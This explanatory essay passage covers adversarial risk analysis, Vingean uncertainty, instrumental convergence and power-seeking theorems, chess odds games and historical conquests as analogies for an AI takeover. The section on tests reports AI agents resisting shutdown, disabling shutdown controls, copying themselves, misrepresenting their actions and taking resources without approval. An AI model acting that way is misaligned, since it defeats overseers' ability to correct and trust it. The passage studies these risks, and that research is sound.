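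Defending only B is now the worse plan, because it does nothing in the cases where the attacker learns that B would fail. The expected deaths under each plan show how much depends on his research:

| Defence | Expected deaths if he cannot research B | Expected deaths if he can |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Both, lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The probability that the attacker uses A depends on what he can learn. It is 0 if he can learn nothing useful, 0.4 if he can find out only whether B would work, and 0.3 if he can find out whether each plan would work and prefers A when both would. Some research would not change his choice. If he learned only that B's chance of success is either 40% or 80% and A's is either 25% or 35%, he would still choose B, because it is better in every case. The defender therefore needs to know only whether what the attacker might learn could change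 his choice.

If the attacker can research both plans, there is a 28% chance that he finds neither would work and gives up. Brown and Cox's conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest in this case holds only for the number of attacks. The chance of a successful attack is 72% whether he can research B alone or both plans, and 60% if he can research neither. Researching both plans instead of B alone just saves him the effort of attacks that would have failed.

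The example is a strong objection to using the 30% and 60% figures directly, but a weaker one to using probability at all. To find the new probabilities of attack, 0.4 and 0.6, the defender only had to know that the attacker could do his research, not what it would reveal. If she is unsure whether he can do it, she can give that a probability *r*. Expected deaths are then 60,000 + 120,000*r* if she defends only B, and 120,000 + 24,000*r* if she defends both. These are equal when *r* is 0.625, so she should defend both if *r* is higher. Ezell and colleagues could fairly call this conditioning on current knowledge, although the 2006 event tree had no place for it.

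The difficulty is choosing *r*. If the defender has no basis for choosing it, Brown and Cox recommend that she consider every set of probabilities consistent with what she knows and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

### When past attacks mislead

More data may not solve the problem. Brown and Cox give an example in which the defender has records of 2,111 attacks and still draws the wrong conclusion. She knows how many attacks of each type there were and how many succeeded, but not that elite members of the attacking group carried out some of them and ordinary members carried out the rest.

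| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Elite and ordinary attackers both succeed more often with B, but the defender sees only the bottom row, where the success rate is 0.46 for A and 0.11 for B. She appears to be about four times as vulnerable to A, so she strengthens her defences against it. A looks easier only because elite attackers made most of the attempts with it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

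Suppose the stronger defence drives all the attackers to B. The defender expects about 11% of their 2,111 attacks, or some 230, to succeed. If each group keeps its own success rate, about 1,030 would succeed, which is also far more than the 615 that succeeded before she spent anything. Her figures and arithmetic were correct, but the past success rates depended on who had attacked what, and her decision changed that.

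The example does not explain why elite attackers almost always chose A if they knew that B was easier. Perhaps A did more damage, or perhaps their 11 attacks on B relied on rare opportunities. If the opportunities were rare, elite attackers driven to B would succeed less than 91% of the time, and the defender's mistake would do less harm. Eleven attacks are also too few to estimate the success rate with much confidence. None of this supports her original conclusion, because she would need to know the attackers' reasons to predict what they would do next.

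### Can analysts allow for what they do not know?

Ezell and Andrew Collins responded in *Letter to the Editor* (2011). The reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), quotes several of their arguments, including the "obvious fact" that when intelligence analysts estimate the probability of an attack, they consider what the terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't do this when the terrorists know more than they do. In the example with two kinds of attacker, an analyst told to consider what the attackers know would still not learn that elite members exist.

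An analyst can often allow for a fact without knowing it. If she knows that an attacker has scouted a building, for instance, she can weigh up what he may have found. Intelligence agencies also sometimes learn what their opponents know by intercepting messages or recruiting informers. But an analyst can only allow for a possibility if she has thought of it and has some basis for judging how likely it is. A more capable opponent is more likely to use methods she has not thought of, so Brown and Cox's objection matters most against such opponents.

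Ezell and Collins also complained that nobody had shown that methods based on "simple toy examples" would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, and the examples show that the formula can give the wrong priorities, but not how often it does so in practice or that the alternatives would do better with real data.

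The two sides also disagreed about the record of expert forecasts. Brown and Cox cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing. This evidence is indirect, because forecasting politics in general is a different task from tracking a particular terrorist group with secret intelligence. The letter cited a US military system for predicting crises, which had targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. According to an evaluation that Brown and Cox quoted, a naive model could nearly meet these targets largely by predicting that each country would stay as it had been. Such a model misses the start of every new conflict, which is what a defender most needs to predict.

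### What survived the dispute

Ezell and colleagues were right that a government with a limited budget has to compare threats, and that numbers make the comparison easier to check. Their method still works for the parts of an attack that nobody chooses, such as how far a cloud of spores drifts in the wind. The National Research Council committee also wanted to keep event trees and add models of the terrorists' decisions, so the two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. One way to combine event trees with decision models is adversarial risk analysis, which derives the probability of an attack from a model of the attacker's decision.

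Brown and Cox showed that the probability of an attack can't be a fixed input when the attacker can learn something that would change his choice. A defender who still needs that probability should recalculate it for each defence she is considering, before she pays for any of them. In the example with 2,111 attacks, she would have had to estimate where the attackers would go after she strengthened A, and how well they would do there.

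In its reply to the review, the department said that it had already put several of the recommendations into its 2008 assessment and planned to start studying models of terrorists' decisions in the 2009 financial year. Parnell and colleagues judged that the 2008 changes did not answer the committee's criticisms. In 2011, Brown and Cox wrote that the department was still promoting expert estimates of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The department also required grant applicants to submit charts of threat against consequence.

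By then the 2007 National Strategy for Homeland Security had put more emphasis on resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly after damage. Brown and Cox preferred this approach because it depends less on guessing where terrorists will strike. For a power grid, they would ask whether the loss of a substation could cause a blackout like the accidental one that hit the north-eastern United States in 2003. Engineers would also need to test combinations of substations, because a grid that survives the loss of any single one may still fail if it loses a particular pair, and a saboteur can look for that pair.

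## Predicting results and aims when the moves cannot be predicted

Brown and Cox gave their attacker two plans, and the defender knew both. A defender facing a more capable opponent may be unable to list the plans, but she can still be fairly sure of the result, just as a club player can be fairly sure of losing to a chess engine. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. It looks paradoxical because the result of a chess game depends only on the moves.

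### The same doubt about the moves, opposite results

Suppose an observer watches Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, assigns a probability to each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5%. Now suppose another player replaces Deep Blue and picks each move at random, using her probabilities. She is exactly as unsure of this player's next move as she was of Deep Blue's, but against a strong opponent she should expect Deep Blue to win and the random player to lose.

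Suppose a game has ten critical positions, each with two moves that look equally good to the observer, and one of the two loses. She gives each move a 50% probability, whoever is playing. The lottery player gets through all ten positions with probability 1/2^10, or about 0.1%. If Deep Blue finds the sound move 99% of the time, it gets through with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. The observer knows that Deep Blue will probably find the sound move, but her probabilities for the individual moves don't reflect this, because she can't work out where each move leads and so doesn't know which one is sound.

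She should also react differently to surprising moves depending on the opponent. If the lottery player makes a move she thought was bad, it probably is bad, and she should expect the game to end sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, she should suspect that she has misjudged the position. A defender who sees a capable opponent do something apparently stupid has the same reason to look for what she missed. But this inference is only as reliable as her evidence of the opponent's skill, and an opponent with an undeserved reputation would also benefit from it.

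### What a prediction of the result depends on

The observer needs to know the goal to predict the result. If IBM had set Deep Blue to lose as quickly as possible, its moves would have been just as hard to predict, but the result would have been the opposite. Its programmers knew its goal because they had written it, whereas a defender usually has to infer the opponent's goal.

The agent also has to be skilled at the task that decides the contest, and skill has to affect the outcome. Skill doesn't help anyone guess the next number on a fair roulette wheel, and a large enough head start can outweigh it even in chess. Contests with many decisions are easier to predict than those with few. With one critical position instead of ten, the lottery player would survive half the time.

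### Options the defender has not thought of

A child can hold any machine to a draw at noughts and crosses, which has very few moves, but only as long as the game stays on the board. The world outside the game allows many more moves. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a machine that turns its own circuits into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent.

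An agent is cognitively uncontainable when it has options that its opponent cannot enumerate. In the strong form, the opponent wouldn't recognise the winning option even after seeing it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because he wouldn't know the facts that make it work. A defender who insists on reading an opponent's plans may likewise be unable to understand them.

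An agent can have options that others haven't thought of without being more capable than them overall. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a simple AI agent whose designers rewarded it for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head. The designers were far more intelligent than the agent, but they hadn't anticipated this.

### From behaviour to aims

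If the opponent's goal is unknown, the defender can try to infer it from what the opponent does. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* imagines a traveller who finds giant metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. She doesn't know whether the builders were making cars or computers, but she can guess that somebody built the structure for a purpose and that the cables are there to carry power efficiently. An intermediate aim like this is often easier to identify than the final one.

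An observer cannot infer which of two aims an agent has if both would lead to the same actions in every situation the observer has seen. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting the keys, which made little difference while keys were scarce. In surroundings with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Watching it for longer in the original surroundings would not have revealed this. An employee who plans to rob the firm after his next promotion may likewise behave until then exactly like one who only wants the promotion.

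The defender could create a situation in which the possible aims conflict and see which one the agent pursues. This worked with the keys, but a capable opponent may realise that it is being tested.

### What an observer can rule out when conditions change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict about what an agent will do in a new situation from its past behaviour alone. It assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, that the observer knows how the agent measures success, and that the agent has correctly learned what each action does in the old situation. The observer still doesn't know what the agent believes about the new situation, because many different models of the world fit the same past behaviour.

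An agent is weakly predictable if at least one action is provably worse than an alternative, whichever of the candidate models the agent has. The observer then knows at least one action the agent will not take. If she can rule out every action but one, the agent is strongly predictable.

The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. A works for 20 of those 40, and B works for all of them. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Nobody has seen how A and B work in the other 60 patients once their blood pressure changes, so each treatment might help all of them or none. The AI could therefore expect A to help anywhere from 20 to 80 of every 100 patients, and B to help anywhere from 40 to 100. These ranges overlap, so the observer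 can't rule out either choice, even though B did better in the patients who already had healthy blood pressure.

Now suppose instead that 80 of the 100 patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and that A worked for 20 of them and B for 70. Only 20 patients are unfamiliar cases. A can help at most 40 patients and B will help at least 70, so the AI will not choose A, whatever it believes about those 20. The observer can rule out A whenever

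B's successes in familiar cases > A's successes in familiar cases + all unfamiliar cases

Here that is 70 > 20 + 20. Records from several environments narrow the ranges, while allowing for errors in the agent's beliefs widens them. Bellot and colleagues also proved that if the agent learns that conditions have changed in some unspecified way, the observer can't rule out any action, however long her record. The same is true if the agent has learned a substitute for the intended goal and the observer doesn't know how the two are related.

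This kind of prediction is more reliable when the opponent is more skilled. A beginner may overlook a checkmate on the next move, but an observer can be almost certain that Deep Blue won't. But she can rule out only the moves she can prove are bad, and a stronger opponent will often win with moves she can't prove anything about. An opponent who can choose when and where to act may also choose conditions for which she has no record.

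### Goals that help with most other goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with many other goals. A robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off, so a robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on. So does a robot that wants to make paperclips or prove theorems. If most goals lead to the same instrumental goals, a defender could predict some of an agent's aims without knowing what it ultimately wants.

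The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a list of such goals in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later proposed a similar one. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), both lists include staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. Omohundro's list also includes rational economic behaviour, and Bostrom's also includes better technology.

Bostrom claims that these things would be useful to agents with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that the second claim does not follow from the first. A billion dollars would help him get much of what he wants, but he is not going to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

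### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made the idea precise enough to prove results about it. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. It follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing moves that earns as much reward as possible. The researchers ask how many ways of assigning rewards to the states would make a given move the best one.

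Suppose the agent can settle in room 1, settle in room 2 or be shut down for good, and the rewards for these outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one of every hundred orders.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state *s* is

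power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where *R*(*s*) is the reward in that state, *V*(*s*) is the most the agent can earn from there on, and *γ* is the weight, below 1, that it gives to each step compared with the one before. The average is over the possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

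"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, under certain conditions, a move that leads to all the possibilities another move offers, and more, is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. It also proves that agents that maximise average reward over the long run tend to avoid shutdown. In a version of Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards instead of the usual score, staying alive is better than dying at once for most rewards, because the player can then reach thousands of other outcomes.

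The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully observable, and that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman AI systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. The proof also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good ones. The paper does not prove the further conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

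### Objections and replies

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires, which may be about anything, including how it gets what it wants. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is its own destruction. This is compatible with the theorem. If the only options were one room and shutdown, each would be best in half of the arrangements. The tendency to avoid shutdown appears only when staying on gives the agent further choices.

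Gallow does find some biases. The agent is biased towards options that leave less to chance, because an option with one certain result may be exactly what it wants, while an option with many possible results tends to average out at something middling. The effect can be small. In his example with three options, the probabilities of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. In many decisions the agent is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because with new desires it might later choose against the old ones. Finally, it is biased towards choices that lead to more choices. If someone offers it ten prizes, one a day, and it can take only one, nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting.

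Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival or resources. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A bias towards further choices would favour pulling the trigger. The example shows that wanting options is different from wanting to live, but it is contrived, since an agent usually has to survive to have any options. Gallow's better point is that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

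Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A reply posted to that paper is that people may well build AI systems that want to preserve their goals anyway, because people are roughly like that themselves.

Thorstad objects that showing AI will seek some power does not show it will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, because they care about other things too. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the related objection that the usual scenarios assume an agent with one overriding goal, which people and other evolved agents do not have.

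Thorstad also questions whether counting the rewards that favour an action can predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. If this predicted what agents would do, designers could easily make dangerous agents harmless. But a sensible agent might see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to how it will respond to Dreamland or to shutdown.

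This is a strong objection to applying the theorem directly to trained systems, because training does not shuffle rewards at random. But Thorstad's optimism depends on training giving AI systems values that outweigh the usefulness of power. He reports that when the language model GPT-4o was told to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model understood why the plan was wrong, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if breaking a rule helped with its task.

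Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. He concludes that there is some truth in calling power an instrumental goal, but that it may not help much with prediction, because an observer often can't tell which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. An agent that could control a bank or a laboratory might find either more useful, depending on its goals. The prediction is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but nobody has a record of how AI systems behave in that situation.

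### How AI systems behave in tests

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and that it is unknown whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a disadvantage. Experiments are therefore a better guide to these models than the theorem is. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that AI agents in tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research have resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Researchers designed these adversarial tests to bring out such behaviour.

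*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) explains that results like these are hard to interpret because a model may suspect that it is being tested, or may play the part that a fictional scenario seems to call for. In one set of experiments, models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple mathematics problems, but a later analysis traced much of this sabotage to ambiguous instructions.

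Their own study used seven ordinary, low-stakes computer tasks. In one, a cost-control system was about to stop a training run that the model had to preserve. The model could save the work and ask for an extension, or it could disable the shutdown controls. In another, the model could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without the required approval. The researchers ran ten models on eight versions of each task, three times each, and checked the files and settings to see what the models had done.

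The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions, so some of these runs may not have broken any instruction. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. Telling the models that success was critical made little difference. Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

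This supports the forecast that a model is more likely to break a rule when it can't finish its task any other way. Claude's attempts to work around restrictions in the incidents Anthropic reported in 2026 fit this pattern. Someone who deploys such a system can act on the forecast by giving it an acceptable way to report failure. But the shortcuts served tasks that people had assigned, so they are not evidence that the models sought power for purposes of their own. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that showing that shutting down AI systems will be catastrophically difficult would take substantially more evidence. However, the low rate in office tasks is only limited reassurance, because those tasks offered very little power to gain.

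### "We cannot say how it would win, but it would win"

Some people use Vingean uncertainty to argue that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity, even though nobody can describe how. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that if researchers build such an AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to have goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that the wrong goals would make it lethally dangerous.

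The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that there is no rational basis for worrying about machines building machines smarter than people, because nobody can say exactly what operations they would have to carry out. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument would rule out concern about any technology that does not exist yet. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

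Häggström is right that we shouldn't ignore a danger just because no one can describe it. Nor should we ignore it because no one can give an exact plan of attack, which a novice couldn't do for a chess engine either. But the lack of a description doesn't show that the danger is real. That requires other evidence, and the comparison with chess provides only part of it.

Skill makes an agent's methods hard to predict and makes the agent more likely to get what it wants where it can act, but it doesn't make the agent an enemy. A patient can't predict each cut a surgeon will make, but expects to be better off afterwards because the surgeon wants that too. The rules of chess guarantee that the players' goals conflict, but for AI, MIRI has to argue separately that the goals will be wrong, and Thorstad disputes that they will be wrong enough for a catastrophe. Even an agent with conflicting goals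 might do better by making a deal than by fighting.

The rules of chess also give the engine sixteen pieces and every other move. An AI system needs some comparable access to the world, such as computer accounts, money, machines or people who will act on what it tells them. The probability that it defeats humanity is therefore

probability of conflict × probability of enough access, given conflict × probability of winning, given both

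Suppose the chances of conflict, access and winning are 30%, 50% and 99%. Multiplied together, they give about 15%. If the chance of winning were only 90%, the result would fall to 13.5%, so even a large difference in skill would hardly matter. If conflict and access were each 90% likely and the chance of winning were still 99%, the result would be about 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show how two people can agree that a superintelligence would win a fight and still disagree greatly about the danger.

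However, access depends partly on skill. A more capable agent can use a little access to get more, by finding a flaw in a computer system or persuading someone to help. The machine that paid a bystander started with only a game of noughts and crosses and some circuits. The defender therefore can't assume that a new system will reach only what earlier ones reached with the same permissions.

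## Estimating how much advantage makes up for a capability gap

A defender whose opponent reasons better may still have more people, money or time. To tell whether that is enough, she needs to know how much of each advantage offsets a given gap in skill. In most conflicts nobody knows this, but chess players do, because they have long evened out unequal games by playing at odds, in which the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or even the queen. If the two players then score about equally, the missing piece offsets the difference in their skill.

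### An engine without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine with special versions for playing at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a match on 29 November 2025 between these versions and 19 players at a chess club. In 31 of the games, the engine started without a rook. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, a little below master level, and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. It won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5.

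That is the score the Elo formula gives for a player rated 2321 who has all the pieces. The sample is small, so the 95% range is roughly 2220 to 2460, treating the games as independent. Most of the human players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings, so the engine may have done better than the figure suggests.

Lichess, the website that hosted the games, gives each player an accuracy percentage by comparing their moves with a strong engine's assessment. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. The winners simplified into endgames where their extra material was decisive. The losers rarely made an obvious blunder, but they eventually overlooked something in a complicated position and lost after a few more small errors.

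The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2400 to score 50% against the engine in slow games at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. There is less evidence for the knight estimate, because only two games in Jerusalem used those odds. The engine won both, one of them against the highest-rated player there. At the start of 2025, the project had arranged eight slow games at knight odds with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin (Leela Chess Zero, 2025). Benjamin won, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, but the match was close.

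### Why the clock matters

Humans do much worse when they have to hurry. Between February and December 2025, the engine played 59 blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. The grandmasters' ratings averaged 2714, so the engine's performance rating was 2909. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, lost a match at knight odds by 14 to 2 and one at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, as Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

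At rook odds, the engine's performance rating was 588 points lower in slow games than in blitz. The project concludes that slow play is worth about 600 Elo points to a strong human at these odds, compared with a usual estimate of 500. Some of the extra 100 may come from the weaker players in Jerusalem. When an opening goes badly for the engine, it often allows a draw by repetition, which weaker players tend to accept. Against titled players in Jerusalem, who tended to play on, its performance rating was 2417, or 492 points below its blitz rating. By either calculation, slow play helps the human more than moving from knight odds to rook odds, which the project estimates is worth about 200 points.

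Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (March 2026) describes a contest in which the engine gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. Kaufman, who runs the versions that play at odds on his own computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. The engine scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed players an extra second per move. After that, only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best result was 25 to 32.

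An extra second per move helped because beating the engine took more than 70 moves on average, so those seconds added over a minute to a three-minute game. Small error rates also add up over long games. Suppose a player has a 2% chance of a serious error on each move. The chance of getting through 70 moves without one is 0.98^70, or about 24%. If more time to think cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the chance rises to about 70%. The engine moved within a second or two in either case, so only the human gained from the slower pace. A defender gains no such advantage from delaying a contest if her opponent can use the time equally well.

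### Engines that expect mistakes

The odds versions do well partly because they don't play as if the human will always find the best reply. An ordinary engine of this type explores possible continuations and spends more of its search on moves that turn out well for the side making them, so the longer it searches, the better the opponent's replies become in its calculations. That works in an equal game, but an engine playing without its queen loses against best play. With enough search, it finds the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them.

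*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the engine treats the opponent's moves. After a small number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. It then continues to search, sampling the opponent's replies in those fixed proportions. Suppose a trap wins (scoring 1) if the opponent makes a natural-looking capture and loses (scoring 0) otherwise, and the capture has received 70% of the early visits. The modified engine values the trap at 0.7. An ordinary engine that searches deeply enough to find that the capture is a mistake values the trap at 0 and chooses a dull move that scores 0.2.

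Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, calculating beyond a certain point made the engine play worse, because the search assumed better replies than its actual opponents would find. The modified engine could use all the extra calculation, and the change added about 150 Elo points to the odds versions' results against humans online. A defender who tests her protection only against opponents that expect perfect defence may therefore underestimate one that has studied her mistakes.

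### The amateur with an extra queen

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post by titotal, describes an experiment from before these advances. The blogger, rated about 1100, played the engine Stockfish and won nine games out of ten with an extra queen. With two extra bishops, titotal scored about even, but with an extra rook, titotal took about 50 games to get a first win.

Robert Miles compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a similar advantage in resources, since the AI would still depend on them for electricity and computers.

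The result with the queen depended heavily on the engine. Stockfish is not designed to exploit weaker players from a lost position. By December 2025, a human needed nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against the version of Leela that starts without a queen. A player rated 1100 would have almost no chance at that speed. The faster games may explain part of the difference, but much of it comes from Leela playing for human mistakes.

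A large enough advantage can still defeat any skill at chess. In a comment under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess reported beating the engine, after several attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. Reducing the engine's options was as important as having more pieces, because by the endgame it had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger.

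Two of titotal's findings also show why the same amount of advantage doesn't always make up for the same capability gap. Two bishops are nominally worth six points and a rook five, yet a two-bishop advantage raised titotal's win rate to about 50%, while a rook advantage raised it only to 2%. The rook usually stays in the corner until late in the game, and by then the engine had worn away the lead. An advantage helps less if the defender can't use it early enough.

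titotal also quotes Kaufman on how the value of a piece depends on the person who has it. An extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level, about 600 when that player is rated 1800, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who will soon lose the knight by accident. Giving a defender more equipment may likewise achieve little if she doesn't know how to use it.

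### Small forces that conquered empires

In war, unlike in chess, a small group can get help from people who started on the other side. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used three conquests to argue that a small AI could take over the world in favourable circumstances.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlán, the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at a supposedly peaceful meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized the ports he needed to control trade in the Indian Ocean, although the other side had more cannons in several of his battles.

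Kokotajlo doubts that better technology is enough to explain the conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country better. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been taking African ports for a century. An AI might therefore need only a moderate lead over its opponents, without miraculous new weapons.

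Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, expected the objection that he had picked famous successes. He answered that three such conquests by people from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be luck, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. This is a fair reply to the charge that he ignored many failures against similar empires. But the three cases are not independent, since Pizarro learned from Cortés. Kokotajlo also found Afonso by looking for another success, which can't show how often small expeditions failed.

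Historians put more weight on the condition of the empires. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* cites the invaders' boldness, guns and horses, but also the divisions within both empires, which Pizarro used to form alliances with local peoples. Kokotajlo's own figures show how much allies mattered in Mexico. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up about 1% or less of their own side, and the two armies may have been roughly equal in size.

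The conquest of Mexico is therefore weak evidence of how many ordinary soldiers one Spaniard was worth. It is better evidence of how quickly a small group can recruit people with their own reasons to fight. That should still worry a defender, because an opponent who can win over the defender's allies can start with a small force. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and dominated the peoples who had helped them. Kokotajlo suggests a similar path for AI, in which a faction with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in control.

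Disease is the other main objection. Another textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, holds that smallpox in Tenochtitlán contributed as much to the city's fall as military resources and strategy. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. But an epidemic can weaken a state more than the death toll suggests, because it kills commanders and leaves fields untended. And Afonso was trying to take ports rather than whole empires. The evidence better fits Kokotajlo's more cautious claim that a moderate lead in technology and experience can be enough in times of disruption.

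Everyone in these conflicts was human, and the defenders could learn. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and destroyed four columns of their reinforcements, although he failed to retake the capital. If the Spaniards' advantage had been in reasoning ability instead of experience, his side might not have caught up. We can't infer from the conquests how a conflict would go if one side were as far beyond people in strategy as Leela is in chess.

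### How often the weaker side wins a war

A count of many wars is less open to the charge of picking famous cases. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in the book *How the Weak Win Wars*, counted the results of about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. The weaker side won 28.5% of them, and its share rose over time:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
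|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Strength here means population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, so a state reaches a ratio of ten to one with only 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent. The United States had about ten times the population of North Vietnam and ten times the soldiers, which makes it roughly 100 times as strong on this measure. Arreguín-Toft then halves the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments, which reduces the ratio to about 50.

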